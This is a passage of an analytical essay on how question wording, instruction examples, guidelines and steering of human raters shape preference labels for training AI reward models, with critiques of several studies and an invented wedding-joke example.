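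The smaller differences are uncertain. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between the two orders on separate screens. Based on the published percentages, this difference would be only about 2.1 standard errors even if every label were independent. Comparing the same tweets could make the test somewhat more sensitive, but allowing for differences between raters, as the researchers say they did, should have the opposite effect. The 6.7-point gap between the lowest and highest shares of hate speech is much more certain. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it would still be about five standard errors.

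An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), summarised by Kern and colleagues, found a larger effect of order. Asking about hate speech on the second screen instead of the first lowered the share of text labelled as hate speech from 46.6% to 39.3%. The size of the effect can therefore vary a lot, even with the same kind of task and the same change of layout.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The models did not all do best at predicting labels from their own layout, as they should have if the layouts had given raters different ideas of what counts as offensive. One of the measures was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random tweet labelled as offensive than to a random tweet that isn't. It doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling a tweet offensive. On the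 combined test labels, it was 0.846 for the model trained on the one-screen layout and between 0.857 and 0.866 for the others. For hate speech, all five models scored between 0.794 and 0.806.

The models therefore learned to rank tweets about equally well from any layout, although the raters had applied the labels at different rates. We would expect this if layout mainly changes how readily raters apply a label. The result suggests that these layouts would have affected pairwise choices much less, but nobody tested that.

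The labels often differed between layouts. When the researchers took the majority label for each tweet, agreement between layouts on hate speech had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Every layout had different raters, who would have disagreed somewhat anyway, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the layouts. A sixth group that repeated one of the layouts would have shown how much raters disagree when the layout is the same.

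### Examples in the instructions

Instructions often contain examples, and people may copy them more closely than the developer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 collections of questions used to test language models. Paid workers had written the questions after reading a few examples. On average, about 73% of the examples in a set of instructions followed one pattern, such as starting with "How long", and so did about 61% of the workers' questions.

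Those figures don't show that the examples caused the pattern, because some tasks lead people to certain questions even without examples. Many people asked to write questions about how long events last will start with "How long". The researchers therefore ran a small experiment with ten graduate students, who wrote five questions for each of two tasks, with or without examples in the instructions.

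| Task | Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Who or what a text refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The examples seem to have had a large effect, but they don't explain the whole pattern. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if each version produced 50, so either a different ten students worked on each version or the same ten worked on both. If the same students worked on both, those who saw the examples first could have remembered them. Parmar and colleagues don't explain how they handled this, or whether they assigned the versions at random.

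The narrow range of questions also affected the models trained on them. On DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, a model trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions but 31.8 on others. After training on the full set, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, respectively. The differences on the other tests were smaller and less consistent.

These people were all writing questions, whereas a rater who chooses between two replies has no phrase to copy. The rater could still learn an unintended rule from the examples. If a developer illustrates "helpful" with three pairs and the longer reply happens to win each time, a rater may conclude that longer replies are better. The developer can prevent this by including a pair in which the shorter reply wins. To test whether the choice of examples matters, the developer could give each half of the raters a different set, with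 the same written definition.

### Ratings and rankings of chatbot replies

The best-known comparison for chatbot replies is between asking raters to score each reply separately and asking them to choose between two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of replies from an early open chatbot. Thirteen people scored the replies from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and converted the scores into preferences, so a reply that scored 5 counted as preferred to one that scored 4.

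The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. The researchers call this an inconsistency problem and suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score and when they compare. But most of the disagreements involve ties:

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 40.6% |
| One method gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods give opposite winners | 14.2% |

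When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agree when they all use comparisons. They checked one person's choice against the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side called it a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same measure, agreement between scoring and comparing is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. The two methods therefore agreed with each other about as well as one rater agreed with other raters on the same comparison.

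This calculation probably hides some real effect of the method, because it compares a combined answer from three people with another combined answer, and these should agree more often than a single person does with a group. Still, most of the 59.4% seems to come from ties and ordinary disagreement. The same is true of a third method, in which raters saw two replies side by side and scored both. Those scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs, nearly as often as the comparisons did.

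The researchers' examples don't show a clear difference in what raters attend to either. According to their abstract, people gave denser replies higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing replies. In the main text's example, though, people who compared two replies preferred the denser one, while those who scored it marked it down for its density. Each is a single case, so people may simply disagree about density.

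Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice between scores and comparisons matters for training. They collected a much larger set of both from GPT-3.5, a language model, and trained one reward model on each kind. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies to each of 553 new requests, and people judged its picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies directly, the picks of the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, and those of the one trained on scores won 39.2%. When people scored replies instead, the reward model trained on scores did better by only 0.7 points.

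The researchers conclude that each evaluation method favours the system trained with the same method. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead is far too small to support its half of that claim. The 5.9-point difference is about two standard errors if we treat the two win rates as independent, so it is suggestive at best. Because GPT-3.5 produced the training labels, the result doesn't show how human scores and comparisons would differ as training data.

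### What do raters take "helpful" to mean?

Developers have often left words like "better" and "helpful" undefined. Anthropic's researchers wrote that, for their early data, they had largely let raters use their own intuitions about helpfulness and harmfulness. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how far those intuitions can differ with the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third is reassuring. A rater's choice depends on whether she cares most about accuracy, expert advice or sparing the user anxiety, all of which are reasonable to want from a helpful reply.

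To measure how raters use this freedom, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project and had the language model GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair followed each principle better. It could also answer that there was no difference. If at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other, the principles agree. The researchers then calculated

arbitrariness = share of labels that go against the principles, among pairs where the principles agree and the rater has a preference

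In Anthropic's harmlessness data, this share was 28.9%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, raters separately judged which reply was more helpful, which was safer and which they preferred in general. The share was 20.0% for helpfulness, 14.0% for safety and 14.4% for the general preference.

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for going against the 21 principles, because the raters had never seen them. Such a label may reflect some other good reason, a careless rater or a mistake by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged the replies itself, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but that only shows that its judgments match its own reading of them. Many of the principles concern harm, so a rater who answers a question about helpfulness correctly may have to go against them. The higher figure for helpfulness therefore doesn't show that the word is vaguer than "safer".

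Reward models trained on these labels give a rough indication of how much of the disagreement was random, though they can also make errors of their own. On Anthropic's data, two of them went against the principles 21.8% and 22.9% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the raters. If raters had gone against the principles only through carelessness, a reward model should have averaged out most of those errors. The fairly small reduction suggests that many of the labels followed a pattern that the principles don't cover or that GPT-4o interprets differently.

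Buyl and colleagues analysed existing labels and did not vary the wording of the questions. To find out how much the word "helpful" affects the labels, researchers would have to give some raters a definition and others only the word, then compare their labels on the same pairs.

### Guidelines and tools

More recently, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did vary what raters were given. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they built a set of reward models from a large collection of preference pairs, some of which people had checked. They tested three ways of checking the pairs and measured the resulting reward model's average score on standard tests. The starting model scored 71.0.

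| What raters had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also a full protocol, search engines and other AI systems | 74.2 | +3.2 |

For several reasons, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions' wording, so it doesn't show that better instructions produce better labels.

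The same people labelled a different subset of pairs under each condition so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. The researchers matched the subsets by type of task and how controversial the pairs were, but reward models trained on the three subsets before relabelling still differed by up to 0.6 points. That is more than the gain from bare labelling and almost as much as the 0.7-point difference between the first two rows. The researchers don't say in what order the raters worked. If the raters used the full protocol last, they would have had more practice by then.

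The second condition also adds several things at once, and a language model wrote them. Its guideline for a pair could explain an unclear standard, but it could also hint at the model's choice of reply. If raters followed the hint, their labels might improve because that choice was correct, regardless of what they learned about the standard.

The largest step, 2.1 points, came with the full protocol, which required raters to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run code to test it. This changes what raters know far more than it changes what the developer asks of them. A rater who prefers correct code will reverse her label when she learns that the code fails, though her standard has not changed. Several of the tests reward correctness because they include questions with correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

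A developer who only wants a better reward model may not need to know which change was responsible. But if she can afford only one, these results give her more reason to pay for fact-checking than to rewrite the instructions. Liu and colleagues report only the reward models' scores, not how many labels changed. A useful follow-up would give everyone the same pairs and tools and vary only the guideline.

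### Telling raters that they are training an AI

Raters may answer differently depending on what they think their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. In five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, some players learned that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game.

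Those players were more willing to give up money to get a fair split. According to WashU, the researchers' university, they kept doing so even after they learned that their decisions no longer trained anything.

The players' motive is unclear. They may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, which is how the paper's abstract describes their behaviour. But WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* says that the researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool suggests there that players may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about future consequences.

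This difference affects what preference labels mean. If people try to teach the system, a rater who enjoys flattery might choose the less flattering reply because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't flatter. Her label records what she wants the system to do for everyone, not which reply she would rather receive. If people instead become more attentive or fall back on a habit, the label means something else. The effect on labels could be larger or smaller than in the ultimatum game, because a player loses money by being fair, while a rater gives up no money by choosing the more principled reply.

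Most raters know that they are training an AI, and a developer could hide this only by misleading them. The developer can still choose whether to ask "Which reply would you rather receive?" or "Which reply should the assistant learn to give?" A test of these questions should use a separate group of raters for each, because the lasting effect in the game suggests that raters who have answered the second question may still have its purpose in mind when they answer the first.

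### Beliefs about the agent

When raters judge an agent that acts over many steps, their labels may also depend on how capable they think it is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* adapts the regret model to allow for this by replacing the perfect agent with the one that the rater has in mind:

score = sum over the steps of [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is what that agent would earn from situation s, and Q(s, a) is what it would earn by taking action a first. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, the score is minus the regret, as before. If she imagines a clumsy agent, she may prefer a car that takes a long detour to one that drives along the edge of a cliff, even if both cars arrive safely in the clips.

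The paper's driving-simulator experiment used a video to try to change these beliefs. Some people watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All three groups then compared clips of a faster drive with clips of a more cautious one. Both kinds of clip showed legal driving, and every group knew the aim was to improve the car.

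People who had seen the crashes were more cautious than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we ignore ties, a random person from the first group was more cautious than a random person from the second about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't tell whether the crashes made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both.

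The researchers averaged each person's answers before running statistical tests, so they did not treat every label as independent. Their exclusions are a bigger concern. Only 146 of 259 people passed the checks, which required extreme confidence that safe driving was better than a crash or running a red light. The main analysis then used only answers given with extreme confidence. A video of the car crashing could affect both who passes and which answers people feel sure about, so part of the difference between the groups may come from which answers remained.

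A separate simulation in the paper tested which rater beliefs lead to the best agent, and found that accurate beliefs usually helped, but not always. The agent had to cross a small grid with a cliff, and it made random moves at a fixed rate. Artificial raters labelled its behaviour while assuming some rate of random moves, which could be wrong. When half of the agent's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an agent that earned −7.36 on average, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect control. When the agent made no random moves, raters who assumed perfect control produced an agent that earned 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who expected half of its moves to be random. But when a tenth of its moves were random, the agent earned more if raters assumed perfect control than if they knew the true rate (3.11 against 1.47).

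The same issue arises when raters judge a language model agent partway through a long task. A rater who thinks the agent can recover from mistakes may favour an ambitious first step, while a rater who expects it to get stuck may favour a safer step.

### The missing experiment on wording

Randomised tests that change only the wording of a question about pairs of language-model replies still seem to be very rare in 2025 and 2026. The grid-world experiments changed only the wording, but their raters judged clips of a van, and the best evidence on text comes from absolute labels such as "hate speech". This makes it hard to say how many preference labels would change if a developer replaced "better" with "more helpful".

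A basic version of the experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign raters to one of these questions about the same pairs:

1. "Which reply is better?"
2. "Which reply is better?", asked of a second, separate group
3. "Which reply is more helpful?"
4. "Which reply is more helpful?", with a short definition
5. "Which reply is worse?"

The repeated question measures how much two groups disagree when the wording is the same. Without it, researchers could easily mistake ordinary disagreement for an effect of wording, or miss a real effect. Suppose that each pair has a reply that raters favour with probability 0.75. Two raters who read the same question will agree on 62.5% of pairs. If a new question reverses the favoured reply on a fifth of the pairs, agreement between a rater who reads the old question and one who reads the new one falls only to 57.5%. This five-point drop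 is easy to overlook, but the new labels would train the reward model to prefer the opposite reply on a fifth of the pairs.

Researchers could find such reversals more easily by choosing pairs in which two qualities conflict, such as a correct but curt reply and a friendly one with a small error. They could then use the same kind of regression as for the delivery grid to estimate how much weight raters give to correctness and friendliness under each question.

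## When should raters be steered towards a standard?

Training and wording can sometimes shift labels, so developers have to decide when to use them. For example, suppose a man writing a speech for his sister's wedding asks a chatbot for a joke about his family's religion. Reply A plays on a familiar stereotype and is funnier, while reply B is milder. When ten raters are asked "Which reply is better?", six choose A. The two raters who belong to the religion both choose B.

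### The case for steering

The usual fitting program assumes that all ten raters share one reward function and differ only by chance, so it gives A a slightly higher score, by about 0.41. But the six may have judged which joke was funnier, while the four judged which was safe to tell in front of grandparents. In that case, no rater has the slight preference for A that the score implies. If the developer asks "Which joke would the wedding guests enjoy more?", the raters at least answer the same question, and the program's assumption is closer to the truth.

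She could also change the program, for instance by fitting a separate reward function to each group of raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for changing the labels instead, because even a perfect model of how people choose might be hard to compute with, need too many labels or lack another model's theoretical guarantees. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but a closer match doesn't always help. On the delivery grid, labels from raters trained on partial return matched the program's assumption better than the control group's labels did, but led to worse driving.

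Another argument for steering is that no wording is neutral. "Which reply is better?" leaves open whether the joke should suit the speaker, the guests or the company that runs the chatbot, so each rater has to decide. The developer therefore influences the labels even if she tries not to, but how much depends on the wording. She leaves raters to judge the jokes if she asks which one the guests would enjoy more, but makes the judgment for them if she says that a joke with a stereotype always loses.

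### What steering can remove

Suppose the developer adds that instruction, and nine of the ten raters now choose B. A's lead of 0.41 has become a lead of 2.2 for B, although neither the jokes nor the raters' sense of humour has changed. If the developer wants a chatbot that avoids stereotypes, she has the labels she needs. But they record little more than whether a joke contains a stereotype, and they no longer show that most raters thought A was better.

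The data will also look more reliable. Two raters drawn at random from the ten agreed 47% of the time before the instruction and 80% of the time after it. The increase shows that the raters have learned the rule, but it is not evidence that the rule is good. To find out whether B is the better reply, the developer would need information from outside the labelling, such as which joke people end up using in their speeches.

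Serena Booth, who co-wrote the paper on the grid-world experiments, makes a broader complaint in *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy* (2025), published by CNTR, a research centre at Brown University. She says developers often screen raters for agreeable preferences, tell them what words like "helpful" should mean, and then fit a reward function under their own assumptions. She thinks this process leaves the meaning of the original preferences unrecognisable. She accepts that developers have to assume something, because the labels alone do not determine a reward function, but warns that the assumption may not preserve what people preferred.

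Her complaint is compatible with her experiments. Steering can make labels easier to learn from but also a worse record of what the raters thought. Some of the disagreement it removes may be worthless, since a rater with no settled opinion about the jokes still has to pick one of them. The developer can't tell how much of the lost disagreement was worthless unless she measured it before steering.

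### One shared reading or many separate views

Whether the lost disagreement matters depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches to labelling text. In *prescriptive* labelling, the guidelines express one belief, and raters apply it so that a system can learn to apply it too. In *descriptive* labelling, raters follow their own beliefs, and the dataset is a detailed survey of those beliefs. The researchers advise dataset builders to choose one approach deliberately and document how the raters worked.

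Under a prescriptive guideline against stereotypes, a rater who chooses joke A has made a mistake, and the developer should correct her or clarify the guideline. In a descriptive project, the six-to-four split is the finding, so correcting any of the raters would falsify it. A developer can't decide how to handle disagreement without first choosing between these approaches.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a dataset meant for a content moderation system. For a descriptive dataset, its makers might define hate more loosely, using only some of the criteria. Raters still get a definition, so descriptive labelling reduces steering but doesn't eliminate it.

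Descriptive labelling also needs many raters. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey of research that preserves differences between raters, cites an earlier review's conclusion that learning from disagreement takes large datasets with many judgments per item. With ten raters, the 60% share for joke A has a standard error of about 15 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 96 raters for this one pair. A developer with a modest budget can learn how groups of raters tend to differ across many pairs, but not what the public thinks of each joke.

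Prescriptive datasets have a different weakness. Raters rarely record which guidelines they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. If the labels for joke B carried the note "stereotype rule", the developer could later relax that rule and know which pairs needed new labels.

### Three roles for raters

Coyne starts by asking why a developer should act on a rater's judgment at all. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide *evidence* about something the designers don't know, whether a fact or a community's views. Or they may exercise *authority* on behalf of the population, which gives the designers a reason to follow the raters' decision even if they disagree with it.

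Each role calls for different questions and training. The questions below adapt Coyne's examples to the wedding joke. He says less about training, but the kind that suits each role follows fairly directly from his account.

| Role | Suitable question | Suitable training | Response to a 6–4 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which joke fits company policy better?" | Worked examples with the designers' answers | The designers decide |
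| Evidence about facts | "Which joke describes the religion's customs correctly?" | How to check the customs | Check further, or follow the majority |
| Evidence about a community | "Which joke would most guests find more offensive?" | An explanation of the question, without model answers | Record the split |
| Authority | "Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke?" | An explanation of how the answers will be used | Apply a voting rule agreed in advance |

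The same rater could choose different jokes in answer to these questions. She might think that joke A breaks company policy, that most guests would laugh at it anyway, and that the chatbot should be free to tell it. If the developer asks only which reply is better, the label won't show which of these judgments she used.

OpenAI's researchers were open about the role of InstructGPT's labellers, writing in a passage that Coyne quotes that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This is extension, and so is hiring raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. It would be a mistake to read InstructGPT's labels as a survey of public opinion, and the researchers didn't present them as one. Teaching raters the researchers' own standard was consistent with the study's aim.

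The researchers' instructions were less clear. They told raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, her own view or the community's. Three conscientious raters could judge the wedding jokes by three different standards and all believe they were following the instructions. More training in the researchers' standard would have suited this project.

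The same training would ruin a project that relied on raters' authority. Coyne argues that raters have authority only as a random or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect. If the designers select raters who agree with them, teach them through worked examples and overrule them when they deviate, the group loses the independence that gave its decisions authority. It is easier to combine relying on raters' authority with using their judgments as evidence. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because the jury is likely to be right and because its members were randomly chosen.

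Even with an independent group, the developer still has to choose how much each rater's vote counts. Coyne cites jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and requires the developer to choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. In the wedding example, both members of the religion chose joke B, while six of the other eight raters chose A. If the raters' choices stay the same but the developer gives members of the religion half the votes, A's share falls from 60% to 37.5% and B wins.

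### Choosing a role

Coyne recommends choosing raters' role according to what would make an answer correct. If a chatbot gives a medication dose, raters should provide evidence about the correct dose. If the question is whether some words are offensive, they should provide evidence of what the community thinks. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard can settle the matter, either extension or authority may be appropriate. For a chatbot's tone he leans towards extension, because the company has a right to decide how its product talks. He recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Another advantage of extension is that the company clearly remains responsible for the results.

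The wedding joke doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories. The company could call it a matter of tone and apply its own policy, or a matter of offence and ask members of the religion. Whoever classifies the question, normally the designer, largely decides whose judgment counts. Coyne's scheme makes that classification easier to criticise if the company says which role it gave its raters, but it can't prevent a company from calling a contested issue "style" to keep control of it.

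These considerations support steering raters when the designers are entitled to set the standard and say that it is theirs, or when they can check the standard against facts. They count against teaching raters the answers when the developer wants to know what raters think, though the developer should still make sure they understand the question.

### RLHF as a survey and as content moderation

Developers often want both to apply their own standard and to record what people think. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest* that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers elicit, filter and combine people's judgments as in a survey, but the result determines what a chatbot may say, which makes the process resemble moderation too.

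Survey researchers and moderation teams take opposite views of steering. A survey researcher would consider it leading to tell raters that jokes with stereotypes always lose, while the head of a moderation team would consider it arbitrary to let each moderator make up her own rule about stereotypes. A developer who steers raters can defend this as moderation, but she can't then also claim that her chatbot reflects what people prefer.

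D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, paying particular attention to how developers select and instruct raters. They conclude that current RLHF projects, viewed as surveys, fall short of established standards, including those for defining the population and for construct validity (whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure). They also conclude that the projects, viewed as moderation, build value judgments so deeply into systems that outsiders struggle to examine those judgments. The researchers call for far stronger standards of transparency and scrutiny, because developers disclose too little for people with different values to evaluate the systems.

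Their criticisms suggest that a developer would have to publish the exact question, instructions and worked examples that raters saw, so that outsiders could judge construct validity. The developer would also have to report how it recruited raters and how many applicants the screening turned away, so that outsiders could tell whom the labels represent. They would also need to know how many people judged each pair and what the developer did when those people disagreed. With the wedding jokes, outsiders could then tell whether nine out of ten people disliked joke A or had learned that they should reject it.

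Publishing some of this could help people get around a chatbot's rules. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, which earlier called for developers to disclose details of large training runs, mentions auditors as one possible audience. Disclosing it only to auditors would reduce that risk, but the public would have to trust their conclusions. The question wording and the role given to raters seem safe enough to publish in most cases.

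### Does steering leave raters' goals unchanged?

A developer might object that steering needs little scrutiny if it changes only how raters express their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is all their interventions do, and on the delivery grid that is true by design, because they taught raters the rewards.

A rater who compares wedding jokes brings her own values, so the same claim would need a test. Researchers could randomly assign raters to learn the stereotype rule or to practise for the same time without it. Before and after the training or practice, each rater would choose jokes for a speech of her own, knowing that the rule doesn't apply. If the trained raters follow the rule when they label but their private choices change no more than the control group's, the training has probably changed only how they express their preferences. If their private choices also move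 away from stereotypes, the training has changed what they want, or at least what they consider acceptable.

Finding no change would be convincing only in a study much larger than the grid-world experiments. Researchers should also repeat the test after several weeks of labelling, since a rule that people apply thousands of times may affect them more than one they have just learned.

For some raters, the distinction between goals and expression may not apply. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on psychological research showing that people often construct a preference when asked for one. If a rater has never thought about jokes of this kind, her first opinion about them may come from the training.

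### Combining labels collected under different standards

A developer can use more than one standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several datasets, each under a different preference model, and learning from all of them. In their lottery example, partial return labels show that winning is better than losing, and regret labels show that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

In an invented example of combining the two kinds of label, a lottery ticket costs $2 and wins with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the program has to learn the value of the prize, w. A rater who follows partial return without error prefers a clip of a winning ticket to a clip in which nobody buys one, which implies w − 2 > 0. A rater who follows regret without error prefers not to buy, which implies w/1,000 − 2 < 0. The partial return label alone would allow a prize of $5,000, which would make the ticket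 a good buy, while the regret label alone would allow a prize of $1, which would leave even a winner losing money. Together, the labels put the prize between $2 and $2,000.

To learn from both datasets, the program looks for one reward function that minimises

total loss = loss of partial return labels under the partial return model + loss of regret labels under the regret model

On the delivery grid, adding some regret labels might have corrected the failure that followed partial return training. The researchers leave the idea to future work, so nobody knows how effective it would be when raters follow each standard only some of the time.

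The developer would have to record the rater's training and the question wording with every label. If she merged the files and applied a single formula, the datasets would contradict each other on the pairs where combining them is most useful. She should also use different raters for each standard.

The method is harder to apply to the wedding jokes. On the grid, one reward function can explain both kinds of label, because they are two ways of judging by the same rewards. But labels for accuracy, offence and personal taste measure different qualities, so someone has to decide how much each should count. Coyne, who also recommends collecting such judgments separately, acknowledges this problem and suggests asking whether the weights, too, should be settled by the designers, the evidence or a representative group.

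A cheaper version of this is to keep a small unsteered dataset beside the steered one. The developer could give a random tenth of her pairs to untrained raters, who read only a plain question. If six out of ten of these raters choose joke A and nine out of ten trained raters choose B, she knows that her policy is overriding a common preference and can decide whether to keep the policy.
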